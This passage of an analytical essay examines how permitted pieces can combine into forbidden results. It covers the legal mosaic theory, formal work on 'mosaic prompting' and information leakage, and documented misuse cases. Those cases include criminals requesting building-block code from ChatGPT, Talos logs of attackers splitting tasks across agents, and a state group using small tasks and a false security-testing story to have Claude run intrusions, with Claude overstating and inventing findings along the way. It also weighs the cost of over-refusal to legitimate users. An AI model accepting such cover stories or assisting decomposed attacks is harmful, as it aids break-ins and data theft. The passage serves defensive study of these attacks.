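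Pozen's third objection was that the theory can justify withholding almost anything, since almost any fact is useful in combination with some other fact. By 1982 the theory had spread beyond intelligence. That year the Department of Justice reported a trial court's ruling on records of the drugs that a Navy-run medical office dispensed to members of Congress. The records gave only total quantities and no patients' names, but the court let the Navy withhold them because someone who knew what the drugs were for might work out who had which illness. The ruling was under appeal at the time. According to Just Security, the government used the theory increasingly often to resist requests for information after the attacks of September 2001.

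Pozen wanted judges to examine these claims more closely. The government answers that judges cannot know which other pieces an adversary already has. In *Halkin*, the court quoted a 1972 ruling that "what may seem trivial to the uninformed, may appear of great moment" to someone with a broader view. The Supreme Court added in *Sims* that even explaining why a fact must stay secret could help a foreign intelligence service.

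This is a good reason to give an agency's view some weight. But the agency doesn't know exactly what information its adversaries have either, and has to estimate. Judges can also read its evidence in private. The trial judge in *Halkin* heard secret testimony from the NSA's deputy director and still saw no danger in answering questions about SHAMROCK. Bazelon read the secret affidavits and was also unconvinced. The judges who upheld the claim had read them too, so private review let the judges disagree about the facts, even though it didn't bring them to agreement.

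Closer review would have to require more than an explanation of what the pieces add up to, because the government gave one in both cases. It is harder to judge how likely an adversary is to put the pieces together. An agency could test this by giving analysts the released facts and seeing whether they recover the secret. The FBI tried something similar. According to Judge Williams, the bureau's director published an article in 1982 about a test called "Operation Mosaic", which concerned innocuous-looking information released under the Freedom of Information Act. A requester later sued for the FBI's records on the mosaic theory. In *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the FBI had not adequately explained its response, which included classing some numbered files as irrelevant and others as destroyed.

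### When an AI system does the compiling

AI makes compilation easier for officials as well as for adversaries. In a March 2026 notice on AI and protected information, ISOO (2026) prohibited federal staff from entering classified information into AI systems connected to the internet or to networks not approved for it. The ban also covers "controlled unclassified information", sensitive material below the level of a secret. The notice does not address compilation, so an official could follow it exactly, enter only unrestricted facts, and receive a summary that reveals a relationship that section 1.7(e) would allow the government to classify. The summary would be on an outside system before the government had a chance to classify that relationship.

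The Department of Defense's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2026 Information Security* warns staff that unclassified information can become classified when someone aggregates it, but leaves the user to notice when this happens. A person who spends a week collecting facts may realise what they show, but someone who pastes forty documents into a chatbot and skims the answer could easily miss it. The Mack Institute warns of the opposite error, classifying too much, which can slow approval for sharing intelligence with allies.

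### What the law supports, and at what cost

The courts believed the first prediction, that inspecting a part does not reveal what someone will use it for. But they attributed the difficulty largely to the reader's lack of knowledge. A fact that seems trivial to a judge may be significant to an intelligence officer, so a reviewer who knows more might do better in the blind test. No court ran such a test, and the government did not have to show in either case that a foreign service had made the inference. The rulings are therefore much stronger evidence of what experienced officials fear than of how often foreign services make such inferences.

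The compilation rule is based on the second prediction, that harm can come entirely from the arrangement. The payroll sums had already established that this is possible, and the rule shows that a government takes it seriously enough to regulate it, with a definition strict enough to exclude many false examples. *Sims* is a less clear example than it first appears, because an observer who deduces a researcher's name from a university's must already know a good deal about the project, and some of the harm would come from that knowledge.

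The cases are most useful for showing what is lost when information is withheld. Under the compilation rule, the official has all the items and can restrict the combination while leaving each item available separately. But when an agency has to guess what other people hold, it protects the combination by withholding individual items from everyone. As a result, the public did not learn which 21 institutions had taken part in MKULTRA, and the plaintiffs in *Halkin* lost the chance to find out in court whether the government had broken the law.

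An AI provider that can see all of a user's requests is in roughly the first position. If it can see only one request and refuses it because of what the user might have obtained elsewhere, it is in the second. A user with an ordinary purpose would then have the same difficulty as Sims, who could not prove that nobody held the other pieces.

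## The formal case that permitted answers can add up to a forbidden one

The judges in *Halkin* and *Sims* largely had to trust that harmless pieces can add up to a secret. For AI models, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) offer a general argument in *LLM Censorship*. They argue that a filter that examines a model's answers one at a time cannot stop a user from putting together something it would have blocked. They call the method "mosaic prompting", which recalls the mosaic theory in law. The argument is short, but it is greatly limited by its premise that the user already knows how the pieces fit together.

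### Parts and structure

Glukhov and colleagues treat a filter as a function. Let P be the set of all the pieces of text, or strings, that a provider permits. The filter takes a string x and returns

f(x) = x if x is in P, and otherwise x′

where x′ is a permitted string such as "I am unable to answer". Whatever goes in, only permitted text comes out. The definition leaves open how the provider decides what belongs in P, so it covers a list of banned words, a classifier or a panel of perfect reviewers. The argument therefore applies even to a filter that never makes a mistake.

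The next step borrows a principle from the study of language, that the meaning of a complex expression depends on its parts and on how they are put together. On this principle, a forbidden string w can be written as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where each e is a permitted string and S is the structure that joins them. A user who knows S can ask for each part in a separate conversation. The filter passes every part, because every part is in P, and the user then applies S outside the model. The filter never receives w, so it has no chance to block it. As Glukhov and colleagues point out, Isaac Asimov had already used the idea in fiction. His robots may not harm a human, but several of them each do something that looks innocent, and together they poison somebody.

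In the payroll example, the parts are the totals 660,000 and 595,000, and the structure is "subtract the second from the first". To recognize the result as Ann's pay, the snooper also has to know that the two groups differ only by her.

Any forbidden text can be divided in this way, if only into letters, which a model must be able to produce to be useful. But a user who knows which letters to put in which order already has the text, as Glukhov and colleagues accept. In that case the structure, S, contains everything and the model contributes nothing. At the other extreme, a single answer contains nearly everything, and a competent filter would block it. The argument matters in practice only between these extremes, when the user knows enough to ask for the parts and join them but could not easily make the parts alone. We cannot tell from it how many harmful projects are like this, and Glukhov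 and colleagues say that the risk needs assessing case by case.

They suggest that a user might also learn the structure from the model. This is possible, but a request for the plan of a harmful whole is the kind that a single-response check is most likely to catch. The tests by Uppaal and colleagues support this, so existing safeguards may protect the structure better than the parts.

The argument does not apply to a filter that restricts the model to a list of approved answers, if the provider has checked every combination of them in advance. But the model would then be a lookup table. With 1,000 approved answers, the provider would also have to check 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three.

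Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) write in *Position*, the peer-reviewed version of the argument, that filters that consider several requests together would remain vulnerable. This claim is much less convincing than the rest, because the original reasoning depends on the filter not having the other parts. A stateful monitor that has both payroll totals can subtract one from the other as easily as the snooper can. The claim is stronger when the user spreads the requests over places that no single monitor covers, such as separate accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) later worked out the limits for separate accounts.

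*Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) uses the rule "if p₁ and p₂ are both present, q follows", where q is the forbidden result. A collection that holds only p₁ or only p₂ does not produce q, but one that holds both does. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves the same thing for the capabilities of AI systems, and concedes that logicians and security researchers have long known the general phenomenon. The proof is still useful because it applies only where a harmful result needs several things at once. If every harmful result needed just one, checking each response separately would be enough. Dependencies on several things at once seem to be common in ordinary work, since Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks in which AI systems used several tools.

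### Measuring what an adversary learns

The 2023 argument sorts text into permitted and forbidden, which makes it hard to say how much a permitted answer helps. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures what the user learns. It distinguishes two kinds of adversary. A security adversary, such as someone attempting a jailbreak, wants the model to produce a forbidden output, and either gets it or doesn't. An inferential adversary, such as the payroll snooper, wants the answer to a forbidden question and doesn't care whether the model ever states it.

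Glukhov and colleagues define "impermissible information leakage" as

leakage = p_after × ln(p_after ÷ p_before)

where p_before is the adversary's confidence in the correct answer before questioning the model, p_after is the confidence afterwards and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that a question has four possible answers and the adversary starts by guessing. If the model's responses raise the adversary's confidence in the correct one from 0.25 to 0.75, the leakage is 0.75 × ln 3, or about 0.82. If another adversary's confidence rises from 0.001 to 0.009, the leakage is 0.009 × ln 9, or about 0.02.

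The logarithm alone would rank these two cases the other way round. Confidence triples in the first case and rises ninefold in the second, so the logarithms are 1.10 and 2.20. But someone whose confidence is 0.009 still thinks the correct answer is almost certainly wrong, and is unlikely to act on it. Multiplying by p_after gives such gains little weight. Glukhov and colleagues also considered counting correct answers, which misses changes in confidence. An adversary who goes from 0.55 to 0.95 would have chosen the correct answer both times, although the leakage is about 0.52.

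The measure counts only changes that move an adversary's beliefs towards the forbidden answer. If the model convinces the adversary of something false, the provider has not failed, however much those beliefs have changed.

Suppose the payroll snooper thinks Ann earns one of four amounts, all equally likely. Each total leaks almost nothing on its own, because the first includes ten other people whose pay the snooper does not know and the second does not include Ann. Together, they raise the snooper's confidence from 0.25 to 1, a leakage of ln 4, or about 1.39. A check that measured each response separately would miss nearly all of this leakage, even if its measurements were perfect.

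### A guarantee and its price

To protect against inferential adversaries, Glukhov and colleagues propose a guarantee that the answers to any k questions will together leak, on average, no more than a chosen limit, ε. The guarantee must hold for any beliefs the adversary might start with, within a range that the provider sets. Because the limit applies to an average, a particular adversary could still be lucky and learn more.

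They also describe a safeguard that meets it, adapted from a survey technique that protects people's privacy by randomising their responses. The safeguard returns the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something useless, such as a blank. The probability is

t = ε ÷ L

where L is the most that any one answer could leak on average. (If L is already below ε, the safeguard always returns the real answer.) A blank leaks nothing, so the expected leakage is at most t × L, which equals ε. If L is 0.8 and the limit is 0.2, then t is 0.25 and three answers out of four come back blank.

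But most people ask more than one question. If the answers are independent once the truth is fixed, the leakage from k questions is at most k × ε. To stay within 0.2 over ten questions, the provider can allow only 0.02 for each, which leaves 39 out of 40 answers blank. If the answers depend on one another, the bound has an extra term for that dependence. The payroll totals are an extreme case, because once Ann's salary is fixed, either total determines the other. The extra term is then so large that a strict limit on each answer guarantees almost nothing about the pair.

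The safeguard cannot distinguish legitimate users from others, and a blank is useless to everyone, so a legitimate user gets on average a fraction t of the usefulness of the unprotected model. If t is 0.25, the safeguard wrongly blocks 75% of legitimate requests, whereas Anthropic's classifiers have a refusal rate of 0.05% in real use. Glukhov and colleagues offer the randomised safeguard as an example of what would satisfy their definition, and no provider could use it on ordinary requests at settings close to these.

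A cleverer safeguard might withhold less useful information, but there is a proven limit on how much any safeguard that meets the guarantee can provide. What a legitimate user learns from an answer cannot exceed the sum of ε, the uncertainty that would remain about the user's own question if the forbidden answer were known, and whatever the response reveals about permitted conclusions.

Suppose Ann's manager needs to know her salary to approve a raise. The manager and the snooper want the same information, so no uncertainty would remain, and protecting against the snooper restricts the manager almost as much. For someone who wants a soup recipe, the remaining uncertainty is large and the ceiling does not imply any loss. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that proper defences will inevitably sacrifice some usefulness. Their proof supports the narrower claim that the unavoidable loss of usefulness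 falls on people whose legitimate questions overlap with forbidden ones, and there are many such people in biology and cybersecurity.

Privacy researchers had reached a similar result for databases. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) explains that any informative release reveals something about somebody to a person with the right background knowledge. In the proof, that person knows everything about everyone in the database except one individual, which is close to the snooper's position after obtaining the second total. Random noise is a partial remedy for databases. Adding an error about the size of one salary to a large company's wage bill would hide Ann's salary and hardly affect the total. It is much less clear how anyone could add harmless noise to code or instructions, which may be why the randomised safeguard has to withhold whole answers.

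In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) derive a trade-off differently, by modelling a legitimate user and an attacker as opponents in a game. The AI cannot tell them apart, so any advice it gives is available to both. In one of their games, each player searches one of two places for a treasure, and they share it if both are right or both are wrong. Without advice, each gets half on average. If the AI could advise only the legitimate user, that player would get three quarters on average. When the attacker has the same advice, both get half.

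But they also construct a game in which revealing part of the information helps the legitimate user as much as possible without helping the attacker, while revealing all of it helps the attacker too. A well-chosen partial answer can therefore sometimes avoid the trade-off. OpenAI trains for such answers by rewarding general ones that leave out dangerous details. But this method judges each answer separately, and a partial answer that is safe by itself may supply what another one lacks.

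The guarantee also depends on the provider stating explicitly what adversaries might already know, which it has to guess. If it allows for a snooper who has the second payroll total, the first total leaks 1.39 by itself, and with a limit of 0.2 the provider must withhold it about six times out of seven. Otherwise, the guarantee does not cover that snooper. The CIA faced the same choice in *Sims* when it withheld the names of universities because of what an observer might know about the project.

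### The experiments, and who gains from combining

The experiments that accompanied this work are now mostly of historical interest. Glukhov and colleagues (2024) found that an automated adversary generally learned more from a filtered model by asking innocuous-looking questions than by attempting a jailbreak. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) reported that two models combined succeeded 43% of the time on a coding task, while neither exceeded about 3% alone.

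Both results have serious limits. Glukhov and colleagues used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, but picking the correct option from a list doesn't show that someone could carry out a project. They had only 35 questions in biology and 64 in chemistry, and one of their four comparisons was not statistically significant. In the coding experiment, one AI model wrote the tasks and another graded the results. The rise to 43% was the largest that Jones and colleagues found on that task, and some of the other small models they tested on it succeeded about a quarter of the time without help.

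Their experiment shows that one company's safe model can contribute to misuse elsewhere, which is worrying, but it does not show that harmless outputs alone can add up to harm. The stronger model's answers were harmless. The weaker model had looser safeguards, and its final output was itself harmful, so a reviewer who read it would have stopped it.

Newer models replaced all of these long ago. In more recent tests, described in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that larger models in the same family can make recombined answers more useful for harm. They theorize that greater scale makes scattered knowledge easier to reconstruct but does not create that knowledge.

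Jones and colleagues point out that an adversary who can already do the whole task gains nothing by combining models, and could "misuse" even a perfectly safe model by having it copy out the finished product. A test of combined misuse is therefore meaningful only if the adversary is limited in some way. They propose two cases, one in which the adversary wants to automate the work and must fix a single strategy in advance, and one in which the task is too hard for any human.

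The leakage formula also gives zero for someone who already knows the answer, because the adversary's confidence is 1 before and after, which makes the logarithm zero. This is reasonable as a measure of knowledge, but it leaves out time. An expert who could produce all the parts in a month, but gets them from a model in an afternoon, has learned nothing and can still attempt many more schemes in a year. The formal work mainly concerns what an adversary becomes able to know or produce, but for skilled people the more important change may be how much faster they can do what they already could.

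### A case for the engineer

The formal argument supports the prediction that harm can lie entirely in how the parts are arranged. The payroll sums are one example, and the equation w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ) gives a reason to expect others in any task where a filter can examine the parts but not the structure.

It also shows why the prediction will be hard to confirm in real cases. When S is a single subtraction, the harm can fairly be said to lie in the arrangement. But if S stands for ten years of training in chemistry, the user brought most of the danger, and the model's harmless answers only saved some effort. The equation doesn't distinguish between these cases because it sets no limit on how much S contains, so an investigator would need to determine how much of the work the user did.

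The prediction that makers start from what they have, not from a plan, fits this case much less well. The user in Glukhov and colleagues' 2023 paper knows the forbidden whole and its structure from the beginning and requests parts to fit it. The adversary in their 2024 paper also starts with a forbidden question and derives the other questions from it. This is decomposition, and both users are engineers by the test of whether the maker obtained the parts for this particular project. They resemble a bricoleur only in working within the provider's limits, and neither changes the aim to suit the available answers.

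This is not evidence against bricolage, however, because the argument assumes a plan that nobody observed. The equation holds whatever order events happened in, and it fits the payroll clerk, who had no plan, as well as it fits the snooper.

Spera's framework can start from the stock of capabilities that a system already has. It adds everything they make possible, then everything the larger set makes possible, and continues until nothing new appears. In an example about booking a trip to Paris, two initial capabilities lead step by step to twelve. One is offering a discounted package, which becomes possible only when the flight, the hotel and the insurance are all in place. Spera calls this kind of search "goal discovery", and it is much closer to a bricoleur looking over the workshop than anything in the other papers.

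But the framework needs a complete list, written beforehand, of which capabilities combine to produce which results. A bricoleur may use a cube of oak in a way that nobody has listed, and a monitor that relied on such a list would miss it.

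## Criminals who asked ChatGPT for code in parts

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a case with real adversaries, whereas those in the formal papers are imaginary. The company had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users were trying to develop malicious software, apparently to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. It linked the users to Russian-speaking criminal groups because it had seen them post evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel devoted to those groups.

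When the users asked directly for malicious software, ChatGPT refused. They then mostly asked for what OpenAI calls "building-block code", which they "likely assembled" into something harmful elsewhere. That is a reasonable inference, but OpenAI could not verify what the users did outside ChatGPT.

OpenAI believes that a single Russian-speaking operator managed the accounts. The operator used only a few accounts and reworked the same code across conversations, which suggested ongoing development more than occasional testing. Many of the requests required deep knowledge of Windows and repeated debugging, while others were routine, such as scripts for job applications. The operator was experienced enough not to need ChatGPT to explain how the pieces fit together. In the equation from Glukhov and colleagues, the operator therefore probably supplied most of S, the structure, and so much of the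 danger.

It is less certain that every part was benign. OpenAI describes the code as "not inherently malicious" and reports that its models refused requests that were clearly malicious and had no legitimate application. That is a lenient standard, since most code has some legitimate application. OpenAI's own table classifies some of the code under evading detection, and a reasonable reviewer might have refused to provide it. To that extent, the case is an ordinary failure to catch a harmful response when checking each one separately, and stricter refusals would have helped.

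### The gray zone

OpenAI uses the term "gray zone" for requests and answers that could indicate either innocent activity or abuse, depending on the context. Its examples include translating a text and creating a website. A "meaningful share" of the threat activity it finds falls in this gray zone.

"Gray zone" overlaps with "dual-use", but dual-use describes what someone could do with an output, while the gray zone describes how much an investigator can tell about the user. A translated letter is always dual-use, but it leaves the gray zone once the investigator learns that the user runs a scam.

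OpenAI's most suggestive remark on the subject concerns a different case, a group of Korean-language accounts whose activity resembled known North Korean operations. Many of their requests could have been ordinary debugging or browser development, but OpenAI notes that such work can "take on a different significance when repurposed by a threat actor". This closely resembles Lévi-Strauss's account of the bricoleur, who turns old ends into new means. But a person can repurpose only something that already had a purpose. OpenAI describes no earlier, innocent project that these users wanted the code for, and they may have intended it for attacks all along. If so, "repurposed" is too strong a word, because the code could have had another use but never did.

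OpenAI says it looks at patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions, to find abuse in the gray zone without disrupting ordinary users. In the Russian-speaking case, the pattern included direct requests that ChatGPT had refused, continued work on the same code and posts on Telegram. No reviewer could have found all of this in one answer. The Telegram posts were outside ChatGPT, and a more careful criminal would not have written them. The method was also slow, and the operator already had the code by the time OpenAI disabled the accounts.

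### Did ChatGPT give them anything new?

OpenAI found no evidence that its models gave these users any capability they could not have obtained from several public sources. When it announced the report, the company wrote that threat actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster". If that is right, recombining AI outputs mattered less in this case than the formal argument might suggest. If ChatGPT had refused all the parts, it would have wrongly blocked ordinary programmers, while the criminals would have looked the same things up elsewhere.

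The evidence, however, supports only a narrower claim about the individual answers. OpenAI could compare each answer with what was publicly available, but it never saw the finished software. Checking the parts cannot show that the whole is nothing new. If the pieces looked familiar, OpenAI would have found "no evidence" of a novel capability even if the assembled program was remarkable.

OpenAI also had an interest in finding that criminals gained nothing new. It was judging its own product, and such a finding helps the case it restates at the start of the report, where it asks the US government for "common-sense rules" and wide access to AI. This is a reason to look for other evidence, but not to dismiss OpenAI's, since the company also chose to publish an example of criminals getting around its refusals.

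Most of the outside evidence agrees that novelty was rare. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. It found that AI mainly replaced older habits, such as pasting in code from elsewhere and checking it for errors, largely among people who already had the skills. Beginners got more use from ready-made scripts than from AI. The study doesn't cover state hackers or serious organised crime, and criminals may not advertise their best methods on a forum. But it is a useful check on OpenAI's claim because its data did not come from an AI company. According to TechTarget, Verizon's 2026 data breach report, which used data from Anthropic, found that less than 2.5% of AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques.

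Familiar techniques can still be much more productive with AI. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 people for an authorised security test, paired them by experience, and let one member of each pair use an AI coding agent. Each person had eight hours to look for weaknesses in an identical practice network. Those with AI averaged 15.3 valid findings, compared with 5.6 for those without. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI found a weakness in the internal part of the network, compared with three of the 20 without. The same AI working alone never got that far. The highest individual score went to someone without AI.

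This experiment shows that AI can make a large difference to people who have the same tools and the same amount of time, so whether something is available elsewhere is a poor measure of how much a model helps. OpenAI effectively concedes this in another case, reporting that Chinese-language users were seeking "incremental efficiency", including quicker fixes when their code failed. We can't use the experiment to estimate how much the Russian-speaking operator gained, though, because the participants gave the AI whole tasks, with permission, and used a newer model that could run commands itself.

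OpenAI's claim is also more than a year old. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share of users that Anthropic scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain some of the increase, and the accounts are not a random sample, because Anthropic chose ones for which it had enough detail. By August 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, was telling people to prepare for routine AI-related cyberattacks (*OpenAI Exec Tells People to Expect Routine AI-Driven Cyberattacks*, PYMNTS, 2026). OpenAI's claim may have been right about the accounts it banned in 2025, but it is a poor guide to what criminals can get from current models.

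### Logs from the attackers' own computers

OpenAI could see the criminals' requests but not how they assembled the code. AI coding programs such as Claude Code and Codex keep a log of prompts on the user's computer, and Talos, a research group at the security company Cisco, obtained the logs of some attackers who had been careless. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, is based on these logs. In several cases, Talos also recovered the finished tools and some of what the attackers had stolen with them.

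Cisco Talos calls its sample "a significant corpus" but gives no total, so we cannot tell from it how common any practice is. The sample probably overrepresents careless attackers. Cisco also sells protection against attacks, so its interest is roughly the opposite of OpenAI's.

The logs show that attackers divide risky work between sessions and files, and that this gets past safeguards. The clearest example is a toolkit called Hephaestus. Its operators divided the work in advance among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which had the full objective. Talos found little or no sign that the models objected.

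Mascellino (2026) put task splitting in the headline, *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, but Talos lists it as one method among several. Attackers often just claimed to have permission, and the model then helped with overtly harmful work. A better check on single responses might have stopped this crude jailbreak. Criminals have little need for recombination while a bare claim is enough, but they will have more reason to use it as single-response checks improve. Its frequency in logs from 2026 may therefore be a poor guide to later years.

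Talos also found that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what AI could do for them. Novices built things that technically worked but could not improve them. This is compatible with Guru and colleagues' finding of only a weak correlation, 0.28, between technical skill and the rest of their risk score. Their score measures how concerning an account is, including how much the model contributed, whereas Talos judged what the attackers managed to build. A novice can get a lot of help and still end up with a bad tool. Talos's finding is more relevant to recombination, because somebody has to make the parts work together.

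### Was there a plan first?

The evidence here supports fairly well the prediction that inspecting a part does not reveal its use. OpenAI's judgement that the code was not inherently malicious is only weak support, because its investigators already knew who had asked for it, and the blind test would have withheld that information. The logs are better evidence, because Talos often found it difficult to tell whether people looking for security flaws were working for a client or using that as a cover story. One Portuguese-speaking operator's 64 sessions contained some evidence of legitimate consultancy and some evidence against it. If 64 sessions can leave the purpose unclear, a single answer often will too. Specialised parts probably reveal more, as Lévi-Strauss's idea of pre-constraint implies. For example, code for avoiding detection should make a reviewer more suspicious than code for a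 website.

The prediction that makers start from what they have rather than from a plan fits these cases poorly. According to OpenAI, the Russian-speaking operator turned to building blocks because ChatGPT had refused direct requests for malicious content, so the harmful aim came before at least most of the parts. That makes this a case of decomposition. Hephaestus is an even clearer one, because its operators had written out the stages beforehand. OpenAI published a summary without dated conversations, so some of the Russian-speaking operator's code may have been older than the scheme, but nothing suggests that the operator collected harmless code first and noticed a criminal use for it later.

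Even so, the operator worked like a bricoleur in some ways. They debugged and reworked the same program over many conversations, building each version from the code of the last. They also seem to have made do with the pieces ChatGPT would supply, as a bricoleur makes do with what is at hand. But they requested those pieces for this particular project, as an engineer would.

Asking ChatGPT for code in parts matters less when criminals can use other models. Talos describes an attacker who spent a long time trying to persuade one model to help, then switched to an uncensored one that did the work. Unlike a bricoleur, who works with a fixed stock of materials, a criminal who can switch models is limited by ChatGPT's refusals only while switching is more trouble than assembling the code from parts.

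The best example of bricolage in Talos's study is a spammer who had tens of millions of old email addresses and used AI to build a system that tested which ones still worked. The operator seems to have decided only later to use the working addresses to promote a mobile game. The stock therefore existed before this use for it, as the prediction requires. But it consisted of addresses rather than AI outputs, and the AI built the mailing system to order. The AI's answers also weren't clearly benign, because the model had called the mailing "phishing-adjacent" before it accepted an unverified claim about where the addresses came from.

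Bricolage may describe cybercrime before AI better than it describes these users of ChatGPT. Hughes and colleagues point out that most cybercrime already relies on ready-made scripts, templates and other components that circulate in underground communities. Someone who adapts a script from a forum has to work with what another person wrote for a different job, whereas a model can write one to order. If skilled criminals are now asking AI for scripts instead of adapting existing ones, AI is making them more like engineers, as the made-to-order objection implies.

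## An espionage campaign run through small tasks

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that had Claude carry out break-ins itself, unlike the Russian-speaking operator, who asked ChatGPT for code and did the rest elsewhere. The group used Claude Code, a programming tool that can run commands on a computer as well as write text. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which Anthropic published that November, calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them (four, according to VentureBeat).

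The human operators gave Claude the work as small, innocent-looking tasks and lied about their purpose. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators chose the targets and made the main decisions, such as whether to go from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

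The estimate covers running the attacks but seems to leave out building the software that ran them. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building this software was the hardest part of the system and that people did it.

### When the parts are actions

The espionage campaign differed from the payroll example in three ways. In the payroll example, the parts are text, a person assembles them, and Ann loses nothing until that person does the subtraction.

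In this campaign, the parts were things Claude did to other people's computer systems, such as searching them for weaknesses. A reviewer can judge a piece of code by what it could do, but whether it is acceptable to search a network for weaknesses depends mostly on whether the owner agreed. Companies often pay security testers to do it, and the task looks the same with or without permission. Many of the parts therefore looked benign but were harmful, because an uninvited break-in does harm even if nothing follows it. This makes the campaign a poor example of harm that comes only from combining harmless parts. Some of the later tasks may not even have looked benign. Claude sorted stolen data by its value as intelligence, and a reasonable reviewer might well have stopped that task without seeing any of the others.

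The assembler was largely a program. The attackers' framework kept track of each attack, collected results from many sessions and used them to choose the next request. In a shorter summary published under the same title as the full report, Anthropic estimates that people had to step in at perhaps four to six points in each attack. At its busiest, the framework sent thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected it the next day.)

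The harm also happened during the series of tasks. Someone who gets harmless-looking code from a model may still give up or fail to make it work. When the model carries out the tasks itself, the first successful break-in harms its victim even if the series stops there. The account reviews that Sumers and colleagues describe are less useful here, because a ban stops the remaining tasks but cannot return stolen data.

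When a model carries out actions, it often needs the result of one step to do the next, so much of the assembly passes through the provider's systems, where the provider can see it. OpenAI never saw the finished software in the Russian-speaking case, but Anthropic could follow break-ins from the first search to the stolen data.

### How Anthropic noticed

Klein told VentureBeat that each query looked legitimate in isolation and that "only in aggregate did the attack pattern emerge". Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies how its models could be misused, testified under oath at a December 2025 hearing, transcribed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He said that one of the company's automated systems had prompted staff to investigate within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Anthropic then spent ten days working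 out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them.

Two weeks is a long time when a single break-in can take a few hours. The full report says the attack was detected because it was sustained, so a more patient group might have gone undetected for longer.

At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested an instant flag for anyone who asks a model to find their own vulnerabilities. If the flag automatically blocked these requests, it would stop some attackers but also every company checking its own systems. Using it to prompt a closer look makes more sense, since these requests fall in what OpenAI calls the gray zone.

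Claude's mistakes slowed the attackers down because people had to check its results before using them. It often overstated its findings and occasionally made things up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggests that these errors might explain why so few of the attacks succeeded. That is plausible, but nobody has published a success rate for similar attacks without AI to compare against. The errors also limit how much of the assembly an attacker can automate, because a program that combines outputs will include the false ones. This obstacle will shrink as models become more reliable.

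Anthropic notified the affected organisations and the authorities, and improved its classifiers for cyberattacks. It also began building systems to detect autonomous attacks early and looking for better ways to investigate operations spread over many accounts. These last two efforts are closer to monitoring a series of requests, whereas an improved classifier may still assess one exchange at a time.

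### Small tasks and a false cover story

Graham gave the House Committee on Homeland Security three reasons why the campaign was hard to catch. The attackers used a private network that hid where they were, broke the work into components that looked benign, and deceived the model about what it was doing. The network concealed who was asking, while the small tasks and the deception affected what Claude agreed to do. These last two are easy to confuse. Anthropic's summary describes both as ways of jailbreaking the model, but the full report says that "the key was role-play", meaning the attackers' claim to be doing legitimate security testing.

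Splitting the work hides the project's size and aim. The cover story makes it look as if the owner has given permission, which splitting cannot do. Stopping each would take a different safeguard. A stateful monitor that put the tasks back together would detect a long series of break-in steps, but an authorised security test looks much the same. To tell them apart, the monitor would also need some way to check whether the owner had agreed.

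The framework's design also suggests that the cover story mattered more. According to the full report, Claude divided the attacks into tasks, which went to other instances of Claude. Those instances may have been misled because they saw so little of the attack. That explanation is less likely for an instance that planned the attack and assigned the tasks. Unless the framework disguised the plan in some way that Anthropic does not describe, that instance must have accepted a false reason for the work.

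Evidence from other cases supports this. In the logs that Cisco Talos obtained, an unsupported claim of permission was often enough to get help with openly harmful work, so a lie can succeed even when the user doesn't split up the task. The best evidence that splitting can work without a lie is in the surveillance chapter of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). An Iranian user developed malicious software and a phishing site by dividing the projects into web-development requests that were each benign. Claude refused nine out of ten of the user's openly malicious requests, but its safeguards "performed less consistently" once the user split the work across smaller sessions.

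Anthropic does not mention a cover story in that case. But it gives no refusal rate for the tasks after they were split up, so we can't tell how much splitting helped. The products included fake login pages, and a careful reviewer might have questioned some of those even when seeing them on their own. The user was also building tools with Claude rather than having it attack anyone.

We can therefore credit recombination alone with only a modest role in the 2025 campaign. Splitting the work into small tasks probably hid the operation's scale from checks that look at one response at a time, and it may have led Claude to do some tasks it would have refused as part of a larger request. Nothing published shows that the campaign would have worked without the cover story. Anthropic could test this by giving the same model the recorded tasks without the cover story, then the joined tasks with it,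 and counting the refusals each time. Neither of its accounts of the campaign describes such a test.

### What outsiders could check

Many security researchers were unimpressed with Anthropic's evidence. They mainly complained that the company published no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as network addresses, that other organisations can use to check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. One specialist quoted by The Stack pointed out that Anthropic had not even named the tools the attackers used. Klein told CyberScoop in response that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others it has agreements with. BleepingComputer reported, in an article in the AI Incident Database, that Anthropic did not answer the outlet's requests for technical information.

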